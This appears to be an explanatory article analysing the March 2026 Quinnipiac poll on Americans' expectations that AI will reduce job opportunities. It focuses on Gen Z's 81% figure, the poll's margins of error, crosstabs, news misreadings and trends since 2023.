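# Job-loss fears and Gen Z pessimism about AI in the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll

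## How the poll was taken and what it asked

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of US adults expect advances in artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce the number of job opportunities for people. Among Gen Z, which in this poll means adults born from 1997 to 2008, the share was 81%, the highest of any generation.

The Quinnipiac University Poll is part of the Office of Marketing and Communications at Quinnipiac, a private university in Connecticut. The university provides all of its funding, according to the poll's *About* page. For the AI survey, the pollsters worked with the university's School of Business and its School of Computing and Engineering, and professors from both schools comment on the results in the release. Interviewers spoke to 1,397 adults, including 800 who had a job, between March 19 and March 23, 2026. Quinnipiac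 published the AI results on March 30.

### Sampling and weighting

Quinnipiac finds its respondents by random digit dialing, in which a computer generates phone numbers instead of taking them from a directory, so unlisted numbers can be included. Live interviewers make the calls and read out the questions. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*, interviewers call from 5 to 9 p.m. local time on weekdays, with extra hours at weekends, and try an unanswered number at least three times.

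Quinnipiac's method sheets for individual surveys give more detail. The sheets for its other surveys between 2024 and 2026 differ little, so they are a fair guide to its usual practice, though not proof of what it did in the AI poll. For the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) of May 14 to 18, two months after the AI poll, the data company Dynata generated separate samples of landline and cell phone numbers across the regions of the contiguous United States, which excludes Alaska and Hawaii. Nine in ten interviews took place on cell phones (1,184, compared with 132 on landlines). On landlines, interviewers asked for the adult in the household with the next birthday, to avoid over-representing the people who usually answer the phone.

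The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that everyone has an equal chance of selection. This is roughly true of who gets called but not of who responds, because some kinds of people are more likely to pick up and agree to talk, and respondents never match the population exactly.

Weighting is the usual repair. Suppose that adults under 30 made up 20% of the population but only 10% of the interviews: each of their answers would then count double. Quinnipiac weights its samples to Census figures for region, gender, age, education and race, and to government estimates of how many households have a landline, a cell phone or both. The AI survey contains a visible trace of this. The 800 people with jobs are 57% of the 1,397 interviews, but in the published results 63% of adults are employed, so the weights must have counted working people for more. (A companion table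 of trends from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has 67% employed next to 37% not employed. Those add up to 104%, so the 67 is almost certainly a misprint.)

The March 2026 survey may or may not have been weighted to party identification and the 2024 presidential result. The method sheet for the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) of April 3 to 7, 2025 has neither step, but the pollsters used both in May 2026 and again in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) of July 23 to 27. This probably matters little for the main result. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected fewer job opportunities, a gap of 17 points, so replacing three Republicans in every hundred respondents with Democrats would move the national figure by about half a point.

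### Generations and crosstabs

The 81% figure for Gen Z comes from a crosstab, a table that splits the answers to a question by group. The release breaks down most questions by party, gender, college degree, generation and household income, and a few also by type of job or by how much people feel they know about AI. Each column covers one group and adds up to about 100%. In the Gen Z column, 81% expect a decrease in job opportunities, 4% expect an increase, 12% expect not much difference and 3% gave no answer. So 81% is the share of Gen Z who are pessimistic about jobs, not the share of pessimists who belong to Gen Z, which would be far smaller.

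Quinnipiac sorts adults into five generations by year of birth. The ages below follow from those years and the dates of the interviews.

| Generation | Born | Age in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 1997–2008 | 18–29 |
| Millennials | 1981–1996 | 29–45 |
| Gen X | 1965–1980 | 45–61 |
| Baby Boomers | 1946–1964 | 61–80 |
| Silent Generation | 1928–1945 | 80–98 |

The poll covers only adults, so its Gen Z group leaves out members of the generation who are under 18. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) on AI, taken the previous April, the group's last birth year was 2007, and that year will presumably move later as more people turn 18. The group includes both people in their last year of high school and people who may have worked for a decade.

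The published crosstabs break down answers by one trait at a time. Younger adults may also differ from older ones in politics, education and income, so readers cannot tell from the tables how much of the generation gap would remain among Democrats alone, for example.

### The margin of error

A different random sample of 1,397 people would have given slightly different percentages. The margin of error is the range around a figure that allows for this, conventionally at 95% confidence. This means that if pollsters repeated the survey many times in the same way, about 95 of every 100 such ranges would contain the true figure. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, ran a poll on the same five days and states that it uses the 95% level. Quinnipiac's published margins are consistent with that level.

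In a simple random sample, every person has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally. The margin of error for such a sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of interviews. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, where the margin is widest. With 1,397 interviews, the margin is ±2.6 percentage points.

Quinnipiac reports ±3.3. The difference is the design effect, which NORC defines as the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. (Variance measures how widely estimates would spread from one sample to the next.) Most of the increase usually comes from weighting. If some people count double or triple, the result depends more on fewer answers, and an unusual answer from one of those people shifts it further. NORC approximates the design effect from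 how unequal the final weights are.

The margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, so the design effect is the square of the ratio between the two margins: (3.3 ÷ 2.6)², or about 1.6. Dividing 1,397 by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 880, which means Quinnipiac's sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size. For the 800 employed adults, where Quinnipiac reports a margin of ±4.3, the effective sample size is about 520.

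A design effect of this size is not unusual. For its survey of 1,407 respondents on April 3 to 7, 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave a margin of ±2.6 without the design effect and ±3.4 with it, which implies a factor of about 1.7. Polls from different years can be misread if one margin includes the design effect and the other doesn't. The method sheet for the March 2024 survey of 1,569 adults (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2024) gives ±2.5 at the top, and the ±3.3 that includes the design effect appears only near the end. Someone who compared that ±2.5 with the ±3.3 of 2026 would wrongly conclude that Quinnipiac's polls had become less precise, when both surveys have a margin of ±3.3 with the design effect included.

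With a margin of error of ±3.3 percentage points, the share of adults who expect fewer job opportunities is between roughly 67% and 73%. The margin for this result is a little smaller, about ±3.0 points, because the margin shrinks as a percentage moves away from 50. Both ranges are well above 50%, so sampling error doesn't put the majority in doubt.

The figures for Gen Z are less certain because they rest on only part of the sample. Quinnipiac's release gives margins of error for all adults and for employed adults, but not for individual generations. For comparison, the AP-NORC poll's margin of error was ±4.0 points for its full sample of 1,150 adults, but ±8.8 points for the 239 who were independents or gave no party.

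These margins cover only sampling error. If people who distrust AI were more willing than others to talk to a pollster by phone, and weighting by age and education didn't correct for it, the poll's figures would be off by an amount that can't be calculated from the sample size.

### The three questions about concern and jobs

Questions 16 to 41 of the survey were about AI. News reports often merge three of these questions, though the three differ in what they ask and who answered them.

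Interviewers asked all 1,397 adults Question 18, "How concerned are you about AI", and offered the answers "very concerned, somewhat concerned, not so concerned, or not concerned at all". The question doesn't mention jobs, so a person who worries about faked videos, military targeting or electricity bills can give the same answer as one who worries about unemployment. The Quinnipiac University Poll counts 80% of adults as concerned, combining the 38% who were very concerned with the 42% who were somewhat concerned.

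Interviewers also asked everyone question 29, on the job market. Respondents chose whether advancements in AI are likely to lead to "a decrease in the number of ...", lead to an increase, or "will not make much of a difference". Their answers are forecasts, and someone can expect fewer openings but feel calm about it, perhaps because they are about to retire. The question gives no date or size for the change, so a respondent who expects a slight dip next year and one who expects mass unemployment by 2040 both count toward the 70%. It also doesn't specify which people would be affected. Gen Z respondents may have had entry-level jobs in mind, but the interviewers did not ask about those.

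Only the 800 respondents with jobs were asked question 31: "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete". The four possible answers were the same as for general concern. Of those asked, 30% were concerned, with 10% very concerned and 20% somewhat concerned. Respondents qualified if they were employed "in any capacity", which included a student with a weekend café job but not a graduate looking for a first job. This is a gap for a study of young people's fears because it leaves out those still trying to get into work. The word "obsolete" also narrows the question, since a worker could fear lower pay or a smaller team without thinking that the job itself would vanish.

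The 70% figure comes from asking all adults to predict what will happen to the whole labor market, while the 30% figure comes from asking workers how worried they are about one specific outcome. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure how much safer people feel than their neighbors.

### What respondents heard first

Quinnipiac's interviewers usually ask questions in numbered order, and earlier questions can affect later answers. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *More Voters Think War with Iran Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) separately reports the first 15 questions, for 1,191 registered voters. They cover Donald Trump, the two parties and the war with Iran, then the economy, family finances, gas prices and how hard it would be to pay an unexpected $1,000 bill. The AI questions came right after the one about the bill.

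Interviewers began by describing AI as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", with the creation of text and images among the examples. This is a reasonable short definition, but it presents AI as a substitute for human work, and respondents heard it before the questions about AI's effect on jobs. They also said whether AI would do more good or more harm in daily life, education and health care before they reached the job-market question.

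Respondents all got the questions in the same order, so this one survey can't show whether any of this raised the 70% figure. The comparison between generations is probably more reliable, unless the order affected young and old people differently.

### No question ranked the worries

Interviewers never asked people which of their worries about AI was the greatest, so the poll cannot show that job loss is the leading one, for Gen Z or anyone else. A high percentage on the job-market question doesn't settle this, because respondents never had to choose between jobs and, for example, privacy or war.

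The poll's closest thing to a ranking was a question unrelated to AI, asked before the AI questions. Interviewers read out 11 personal financial concerns and asked which was the biggest. Among registered voters, 21% chose healthcare costs and 4% chose the loss of a job. That result doesn't contradict the 70%, since people can expect a worse job market in the future while worrying more about healthcare costs now. It is also weak evidence about Gen Z, because Quinnipiac published no split by generation for that question.

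In the AI part, jobs appear on one list of reasons, as a reason to support an AI data center. Of the 24% of adults who would support one in their community, 77% gave job creation as a reason. Opponents could choose from electricity costs, water use and noise. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released six months later on September 30, asked people to choose between two dangers, humans using AI to harm humanity and autonomous AI agents doing so, but did not offer job loss as an option.

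## What Gen Z said about jobs, and how precise the figures are

Gen Z stood out from older adults on only one of the three questions, the one about the job market. The table shows the Quinnipiac University Poll's March 2026 results by generation. The two concern columns combine people who were very concerned with those who were somewhat concerned.

| Generation | Expect fewer job opportunities | Concerned about AI in general | Workers concerned about their own job |
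|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 81% | 78% | 26% |
| Millennials | 71% | 81% | 34% |
| Gen X | 67% | 79% | 25% |
| Baby Boomers | 66% | 82% | 35% |
| Silent Generation | 57% | 72% | not published |
| All | 70% | 80% | 30% |

The Silent Generation has no figure in the last column, presumably because few people over 80 still work.

Gen Z was more pessimistic about the job market than older generations, mostly because fewer of them chose the middle answer. Only 12% of Gen Z thought AI would not make much of a difference to the number of job opportunities, compared with 20% in each of the other four generations. Few people in any generation were optimistic, from 4% of Gen Z to 13% of the Silent Generation.

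Among Gen Z, 78% were concerned about AI, slightly below the figure for all adults, and 35% were very concerned, compared with 38% of all adults. Gen Z workers weren't unusually worried about their own jobs either. About a quarter (26%) were concerned, close to Gen X's 25% and below the figures for Millennials and Baby Boomers. Only 7% were very concerned, compared with 15% of Millennial workers.

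Gen Z's 81% on the job market was 11 points above the figure for all adults, but its answers on whether AI would do more harm than good were much closer to those of adults overall. In both groups, 55% expected more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. (In September 2026 the figure for all adults was 53%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll.) Gen Z was slightly more pessimistic about education, where 68% expected more harm than good, compared with 64% of all adults, and about health care, where the figures were 48% and 45%.

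At least about 13% of Gen Z were both excited and concerned about AI. Interviewers asked about the two separately, and 35% of Gen Z were very or somewhat excited, the same as among all adults, while 78% were concerned. Those shares add up to 113%, so the two groups must overlap by at least 13 points or so.

### How 78% became a figure about jobs

Several news reports mixed these results up. In *Survey shows young Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, an article for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Combs wrote that Gen Z had expressed concern about AI "and its potential to disrupt job opportunities", and gave the figure as 78%. That figure comes from the general-concern question, which doesn't mention jobs. On the questions about jobs, 81% of Gen Z adults expected fewer job opportunities, and 26% of Gen Z workers were concerned about their own job.

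The mistake is small if readers take the 78% as a forecast about the job market, since it happens to be only three points too low, but as the share of young workers who fear for their own jobs, it is three times too high. The headline also describes young Americans as increasingly concerned, but the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll contain no earlier result for the general-concern question to compare with the 78%.

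Quinnipiac's release is easy to misread. Its headline singles out Gen Z as the most pessimistic about jobs, but the first results by generation in the text are for general concern about AI. The release also quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, describing Americans as "more worried" about AI's effect on the job market than on their own work, although the job-market question asked for a prediction, not whether people were worried.

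TechSpot, a technology news site, made the same switch when it reported that 70% of people "are worried about the impact on job opportunities" and that 81% of Gen Z share the concern. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that "growing majorities" fear AI will take away their jobs. No group in Quinnipiac's published results had a majority with this fear. Overall, 30% of workers were concerned about their own job, and the highest figure for any group was 39%, among women.

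GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* gives the answer as "30 percent", but Quinnipiac asked only people with jobs. They make up 63% of adults, so about 19% of all adults are concerned that AI will make their own job obsolete.

Unlike some other coverage, The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* distinguished the 78% from the 81% and gave the general-concern figures for four generations side by side. But one of its subheadings describes Gen Z as fearing AI the most, although Millennials, Gen X and Baby Boomers all had slightly higher figures for concern.

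### Whether age is the whole story

Quinnipiac's crosstabs break down the answers by only one trait at a time, so they can't show how much of the generation gap comes from differences in politics, income or kind of work. They do put rough limits on how much each could explain.

| Group | Expect fewer job opportunities | Concerned about AI in general | Workers concerned about their own job | Expect more harm than good in daily life |
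|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 61% | 78% | 26% | 52% |
| Democrats | 78% | 89% | 24% | 59% |
| Independents | 73% | 80% | 34% | 58% |
| Men | 65% | 73% | 23% | 49% |
| Women | 74% | 87% | 39% | 61% |
| Four-year degree | 73% | 86% | 30% | 51% |
| No four-year degree | 68% | 77% | 30% | 58% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 72% | 79% | 30% | 60% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 76% | 84% | 32% | 55% |
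| $100,000 to $200,000 | 71% | 83% | 31% | 55% |
| Over $200,000 | 63% | 76% | 21% | 41% |
| White-collar workers | 71% | not published | 32% | 50% |
| Blue-collar workers | 73% | not published | 22% | 59% |

Gen Z adults are about 14 points more likely than older adults to expect fewer job opportunities. Quinnipiac gives no combined figure for older adults, but 81% of Gen Z and 70% of all adults expect fewer opportunities. Since Gen Z makes up roughly a fifth of US adults, the figure for everyone else must be about 67%.

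Apart from generation, party makes the most difference to people's views of the job market, with a 17-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. If Gen Z had ten more Democrats and ten fewer Republicans per hundred adults than older generations do, that would raise Gen Z's figure by 1.7 points, leaving more than 12 of the 14 points unexplained.

Sex can't explain much of Gen Z's greater pessimism either. Women were 9 points more likely than men to expect fewer job opportunities, but they make up about half of young adults and, if anything, a larger share of older ones. Respondents from households earning between $50,000 and $100,000 were the most pessimistic income group, but even if every Gen Z respondent had come from such a household, income alone would put Gen Z at 76%, still short of 81%. People with degrees were slightly more pessimistic, and many Gen Z adults are too young to have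 one, so education probably lowers Gen Z's figure. Job type made little difference, with 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expecting fewer opportunities.

So differences in party, sex or income probably don't fully explain the generation gap. This reasoning assumes that the gap between, say, Democrats and Republicans is about as wide within Gen Z as among older people, which may not be true. It also can't account for traits for which Quinnipiac published no results, such as being a student or looking for a first job. And no single survey, however detailed, could separate the effect of being young in 2026 from the effect of being born after 1996. If being young is what matters, today's 25-year-olds may answer as Gen X does now by the time they are 50.

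Age matters less on the other questions. Concern about one's own job differed most between women (39%) and men (23%), a wider gap than between any two generations. White-collar workers were more concerned than blue-collar workers (32% against 22%), even though the two groups gave nearly the same forecast for the job market. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to expect fewer job opportunities, but about equally likely to be concerned about their own job. Households with incomes above $200,000 were furthest from the average on whether AI would do more harm or good in daily life, with 41% expecting more harm and 52% more good.

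### How precise the Gen Z figures are

Calculating a margin of error for Gen Z requires the number of Gen Z interviews, which Quinnipiac hasn't published. Quinnipiac says in the method sheet for its May 2026 poll that margins for subgroups are available on request. The calculations here assume 200 Gen Z interviews, so the conclusions are useful only if they also hold for other plausible numbers.

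Two older sets of figures suggest that 200 is a reasonable estimate of the number of Gen Z respondents. Quinnipiac University (2016) printed margins of error by age for a survey of 1,391 adults, almost the same size as the March 2026 poll. The margin for ages 18 to 34 was ±6.91 points without the design effect, which corresponds to a simple random sample of (0.98 ÷ 0.0691)², or about 201, people. That age band is wider than Gen Z's 18 to 29, which suggests fewer than 200 in 2026, but Quinnipiac now does nine in ten of its interviews on cell phones, which probably brings in more young people. In Gallup polling from January to mid-May 2020, 1,217 of 9,194 respondents (13%) were aged 18 to 29. The same share of the 1,397 respondents in the March 2026 poll would be 185.

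With 200 interviews and the whole survey's design effect of about 1.6, the margin of error for Gen Z's 81% is

1.96 × √(1.6 × 0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 200) = 0.069,

or about ±7 points. So the share of Gen Z adults who expect fewer job opportunities is probably between 74% and 88%.

Comparing Gen Z with older adults takes one more step, because the figure for older adults has a margin too. The polling firm Langer Research offers an online calculator with separate tools for a single result and for the difference between two results. For a difference, the two variances add up before the square root. With 1,197 older adults, of whom 67% expect fewer job opportunities, the margin for the gap is

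1.96 × √(1.6 × 0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 200 + 1.6 × 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 1,197) = 0.077.

The gap is therefore 14 points, but it could be anywhere from about 6 to 22. It is unlikely to be due to chance. Out of 200 people, 81% is 162, compared with 134 at the older adults' rate.

Changing the assumed number of Gen Z interviews makes the margins wider or narrower without altering this conclusion.

| Assumed Gen Z interviews | Margin for the 81% | Margin for the 14-point gap |
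|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.7 | ±10.3 |
| 150 | ±7.9 | ±8.6 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±7.7 |
| 250 | ±6.2 | ±7.0 |
| 300 | ±5.6 | ±6.6 |

The margin of error would be as large as the gap only if the number of Gen Z interviews fell to about 50. For comparison, Fox News (2026) reports poll results only for subgroups of at least 100 people.

The design effect for Gen Z could also be higher than 1.6. In the AP-NORC poll taken on the same days, the margin of ±8.8 points for a group of 239 implies a design effect of about 1.9. Using 1.9 for Gen Z raises the margin for the gap only slightly, from ±7.7 to ±8.2 points.

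A more serious objection is that Gen Z gets attention because it had the most striking number, and with enough groups and questions, some group will look unusual by luck. If Gen Z and older adults really had the same views on the job market, a gap of 14 points or more in either direction would still appear in about 1 in 600 surveys. The table of generations contains 14 results in which a group might have stood out. The chance that at least one would look this unusual by luck is therefore about 2% (14 × 1/600), which is much higher than 1 in 600 but still low enough to take the gap seriously.

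The claim that Gen Z is the most pessimistic generation is less certain than the claim that it is more pessimistic than older adults as a group. Millennials are only 10 points behind. If Quinnipiac interviewed 300 Millennials, the margin for that difference is ±9.5 points, and because both percentages are rounded, the unrounded difference could be just over 9, which is within the margin. The differences between Millennials (71%), Gen X (67%) and Baby Boomers (66%) are all well within what chance could produce, so the steady decline with age in the table may be partly luck. The Silent Generation's 57% is probably the least certain figure in that column, because with 80 interviews its margin would be about ±14 points.

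For general concern, the same method gives a very different result. Gen Z was 2 or 3 points below older adults, with a margin of about ±8. Gen Z workers were about 5 points below older workers in concern about their own jobs. If the poll reached 120 Gen Z workers, the margin for that gap is ±11, and the 7% who were very concerned amount to about eight people. Both gaps would be smaller than their margins even if Gen Z had supplied half of all the interviews, which is close to the best case for comparing two groups. The margins would then be about ±5 points for general concern and ±8 for workers' own jobs.

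A gap within the margin of error doesn't prove that Gen Z feels the same as everyone else. The results on general concern are consistent with Gen Z being 10 points less concerned than older adults or 5 points more, but not 14 points more. Gen Z's pessimism about the job market therefore doesn't fully extend to AI in general.

### What the margin of error leaves out

All these calculations treat respondents as a random sample of their generation. Most people pollsters call don't take part, and young adults are especially hard to reach. In Quinnipiac's October 2016 survey, people aged 18 to 34 made up about 14% of respondents, and the pollsters weighted them up to 28%, so each counted double on average. Weighting doesn't correct for any difference in views between the young adults who answered and those who didn't.

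For uneven participation to produce the whole generation gap, young people who expect fewer job opportunities would have had to be about twice as likely to complete the interview as other young people, with no such pattern among older people. This assumes that Gen Z's true figure was 67%, the same as for older adults, rather than the 81% in the sample. Such a large difference in participation seems unlikely for a survey that opened with questions about Donald Trump and the war with Iran. A smaller difference that inflated the gap by a few points is easy to believe.

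Elections offer a rare check on a poll's total error because the votes are counted. Gigafact's fact-check *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a 2016 American Statistical Association study that compared 4,221 late-campaign polls with the results and put the real margin of error at ±6 to 7 points, about twice the usual ±3. Quinnipiac's figures on AI and job opportunities can't be checked this way because there is no vote to compare them with. If the same doubling applied to them, the share of all adults who expect fewer job opportunities would be between 63% and 77%, still a clear majority.

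Doubling the margin for the generation gap, which would make it about ±15 points and slightly larger than the gap itself, is probably too harsh. Much of the extra error in polls comes from biases that push many respondents in the same direction, and a bias that raises the figures for young and old people equally doesn't change the gap between them. Only errors that affect Gen Z differently from older adults can create or hide a gap.

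Wording could be one of those. Fox News warns alongside its own results that question wording and order can influence them, separately from sampling error. Quinnipiac's interviewers offered "a decrease" before "an increase" in the job-market question, but there is no obvious reason why that order should affect a 20-year-old more than a 60-year-old. The phrase "job opportunities" could affect age groups differently, because a student or recent graduate may think of openings to apply for, while someone with a steady job may think of the total number of jobs in the economy. If so, part of the 14 points reflects people understanding the question differently. Quinnipiac could test this by asking half of a future sample about "job openings" and the other half about "the total number of jobs".

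## How answers changed across Quinnipiac's polls, 2023 to 2026

The share of US adults who expect AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share of workers concerned about their own jobs changed less, from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The table gives these results and three others from the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). A dash means the trend tables have no result for that poll. The table omits the general-concern question because it has no result before March 2026.

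| Share of respondents | May 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect fewer job opportunities | – | 56% | 70% |
| Workers concerned about their own job | 24% | 21% | 30% |
| Expect more harm than good in daily life | – | 44% | 55% |
| Expect more harm than good in education | – | 54% | 64% |
| Think the leaders of AI development don't represent their interests | – | 37% | 47% |

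AI was a minor topic in the May 2023 poll, which was mostly about the presidential race. According to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023), 54% of the 1,819 adults thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help. Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac polling analyst, said the pessimistic view was clearly more common "with the exception of the youngest Americans". That exception is the earliest sign in these polls of young adults' views on AI, and it is the opposite of the Gen Z pessimism reported in March 2026, although the 2023 question was about humanity rather than jobs.

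Between 2025 and 2026, adults became gloomier about what AI would do to jobs and daily life, but their trust in its answers hardly changed. In April 2025, 75% thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and a year later 76% did. In both polls, 21% felt that AI affected their daily lives a lot. The share who had used AI to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and among Gen Z from 42% to 63%.

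### Gen Z and the other generations

Gen Z was not unusually pessimistic about the job market in April 2025. The Quinnipiac University Poll that month found pessimism at 61% among both Gen Z and Millennials, and at 56% among both Gen X and Baby Boomers. The arrows in the table show changes from April 2025 to March 2026.

| Generation | Expect fewer job opportunities | Workers concerned about their own job | Expect more harm than good in daily life |
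|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 61% → 81% | 19% → 26% | 42% → 55% |
| Millennials | 61% → 71% | 24% → 34% | 40% → 52% |
| Gen X | 56% → 67% | 23% → 25% | 42% → 57% |
| Baby Boomers | 56% → 66% | 18% → 35% | 51% → 58% |
| Silent Generation | 33% → 57% | not published | 43% → 48% |
| All | 56% → 70% | 21% → 30% | 44% → 55% |

Gen Z's pessimism on the job-market question rose 20 points, about twice as much as that of Millennials, Gen X or Baby Boomers. The Silent Generation's rose 24 points, but it started far below everyone else's, and the Silent Generation was still the least pessimistic in 2026. Its figures also come from few interviews. If Quinnipiac reached 80 people of that age in each poll, the true rise could be from about 5 to 43 points.

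Much of the change among Gen Z came from a drop in the share who expected AI to increase the number of job opportunities, from 15% in April 2025 to 4% in March 2026. The 2025 figure was slightly higher than the 13% among all adults. The share of Gen Z who thought AI would not make much of a difference fell from 20% to 12%.

Gen Z also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on daily life. In April 2025, 47% of Gen Z expected AI to do more good than harm, the highest share of any generation, and 42% expected more harm. In March 2026, 36% expected more good and 55% expected more harm. Older generations became more pessimistic too. The share expecting more harm rose by 15 points in Gen X, compared with 13 in Gen Z.

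Millennials and Gen X caught up with Gen Z in their pessimism about AI in education. In April 2025, 64% of Gen Z expected AI to do more harm than good there, compared with 53% of Millennials and 53% of Gen X. A year later, the share was between 66% and 68% in all three generations.

Concern about one's own job rose most among Baby Boomer workers, from 18% to 35%. If each poll included 100 of them, the margin of error for that change would be about ±15 points, so the rise is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Among Gen Z workers, concern rose from 19% to 26%, less than among workers as a whole.

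Gen Z had the largest rise in the share who thought the people or organizations leading AI development did not represent their interests. That share went from 36% to 52%, compared with a 10-point rise among all adults.

### Which changes are larger than chance

The margin for a change between two polls works like the margin for a gap between two generations. The calculations again assume 200 Gen Z interviews in each poll, with a design effect of 1.6 for March 2026 and 1.7 for April 2025. For the share of Gen Z expecting fewer job opportunities, the margin is

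1.96 × √(1.7 × 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 200 + 1.6 × 0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 200) = 0.112,

or about ±11 points. The 20-point rise is well outside it. The margin would only be as large as the rise if each poll had reached just 60 or so Gen Z adults.

| Change from April 2025 to March 2026 | Points | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All adults: expect fewer job opportunities | +14 | ±4.4 |
| Gen Z: expect fewer job opportunities | +20 | ±11.2 |
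| All workers: concerned about their own job | +9 | ±5.4 |
| Gen Z workers: concerned about their own job | +7 | ±13.5 |
| All adults: expect more harm in daily life | +11 | ±4.6 |
| Gen Z: expect more harm in daily life | +13 | ±12.5 |

The 7-point rise in Gen Z workers' concern about their own jobs could easily be chance. The ±13.5-point margin assumes that 120 of the 200 Gen Z adults in each poll had a job, but even if all 200 had been working, the margin would be ±10.5 points, still larger than the rise. Young workers' concern could still have risen as much as other workers' did, or more, and polls of this size could easily miss it.

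Gen Z's 13-point rise on the daily-life question barely exceeds the margin of error. With 180 interviews in each poll instead of 200, it would fall just inside the margin.

The evidence that Gen Z changed more than older people did is weaker. In April 2025, Gen Z was about 6 points more likely than older adults to expect fewer job opportunities (61% compared with about 55%), a gap well within the margin of error. By March 2026 the gap had grown by about 8 points, to 14, but the margin of error for that growth is about ±12 points because it combines the uncertainty of four figures. Gen Z and Millennials were equally likely to expect fewer opportunities in 2025, and Gen Z was 10 points more likely to in 2026. That change is also within the margin of error, which is about ±15 points if each poll included 300 Millennials.

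The polls are good evidence that Gen Z became more pessimistic about the job market, and that by March 2026 it was more pessimistic than older adults. They are only weak evidence that Gen Z's views changed faster than everyone else's. A third poll with the same question would help a lot, because a gap that appeared by chance would probably shrink.

Among workers of all ages, the increase in concern about their own jobs depends heavily on the starting year. The share who were concerned rose 9 points from April 2025 (21%) to March 2026 (30%), but the rise from May 2023 (24%) was only 6 points, barely more than the margin of error of about ±5 (assuming that around 1,000 of the adults in the 2023 poll had a job). Quinnipiac described the 2025 figure as "essentially unchanged" from 2023, which is right because a 3-point fall is within the margin of error.

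More than half of that increase probably came from the quarter or so of workers who described their job as "something else" or gave no answer. Concern rose from 25% to 32% among white-collar workers and from 20% to 22% among blue-collar workers. For the overall figure to reach 30%, concern among the remaining workers must have risen from roughly 16% to 37%. This estimate is rough because it starts from rounded percentages, and Quinnipiac published no breakdown of what these people do.

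### How comparable the polls are

Quinnipiac worded the job-market and own-job questions the same way in April 2025 and March 2026, and its interviewers first read out the same description of AI, but several other things changed.

The published margins of error aren't directly comparable, because the March 2026 margins include the design effect and the April 2025 margins don't. The 2025 margins were ±2.5 points for the 1,562 adults surveyed and ±3.3 for the 867 who had jobs. With the design effect, they would be about ±3.2 and ±4.3, nearly the same as in 2026.

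Gen Z also gained people who turned 18 between the two surveys, as its last birth year moved from 2007 to 2008. They make up about one in twelve Gen Z adults in 2026. Even if all of them expected fewer job opportunities and nobody else in the generation had changed their mind, the Gen Z figure would have risen only from 61% to about 64%, so the extra birth year can't explain the rise to 81%.

The weighting may also have changed. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) didn't weight its April 2025 survey by party identification or past vote, but it may have done so in March 2026. A different balance of parties could not have produced the main result, because pessimism about the job market rose by 10 points among Republicans, 13 among Democrats and 16 among independents.

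Workers' concern about their own jobs rose from 16% to 26% among Republicans and from 18% to 34% among independents, but fell from 31% to 24% among Democrats. The drop among Democrats is within the likely margin of error of about ±10 points. Still, the size of the overall increase depends more on the party balance of the sample for this question than for the one about the job market.

The questions before the job-market question also differed. In 2025, Quinnipiac first asked whether respondents would be comfortable with AI screening job applications, loans and insurance claims. In 2026, it dropped those questions and instead asked how excited and how concerned people were about AI, and whether it was developing faster than they expected. Either set could have made respondents wary. There is no clear reason to think the 2026 set did so much more strongly, but the two polls can't rule it out.

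A change in wording mostly explains the apparent rise in the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in medicine, from 24% in April 2025 to 45% in March 2026. Quinnipiac asked about "medical advances" in 2025 and "health care" in 2026. The word "advances" implies something good, while "health care" may bring to mind insurance claims or a chatbot in place of a doctor. Quinnipiac left this pair of questions out of its trend tables.

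Finally, Quinnipiac interviewed a new sample each time, so the rise from 61% to 81% is a net change between two groups of young adults. It doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds or in which direction, as a panel that re-interviewed the same people could. But a bias in who agrees to talk largely cancels out when the samples are compared, as it does with the gap between generations, unless that bias grew or shrank between the polls.

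### The September 2026 poll

Quinnipiac published another AI poll on September 30, 2026, but it does not appear to have repeated the job questions. The reported results cover human survival, daily life, trust in AI companies, safety rules and the pace of development. The March 2026 figures therefore seem to be Quinnipiac's latest on employment, and the 81% for Gen Z still comes from a single survey.

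The question about daily life is the only clear link to the earlier polls. In September 2026, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 55% in March, and 34% expected more good both times. Quinnipiac called this "little changed". On this question, the sharp turn against AI between April 2025 and March 2026 had neither continued nor reversed by September. It is unknown whether job forecasts also held steady, because the two can move separately. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Baby Boomers expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 10 points, while the share expecting more good than harm in daily life also rose, from 30% to 33%.

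In more recent Gallup data, 27% of U.S. workers worried about technology making their own jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

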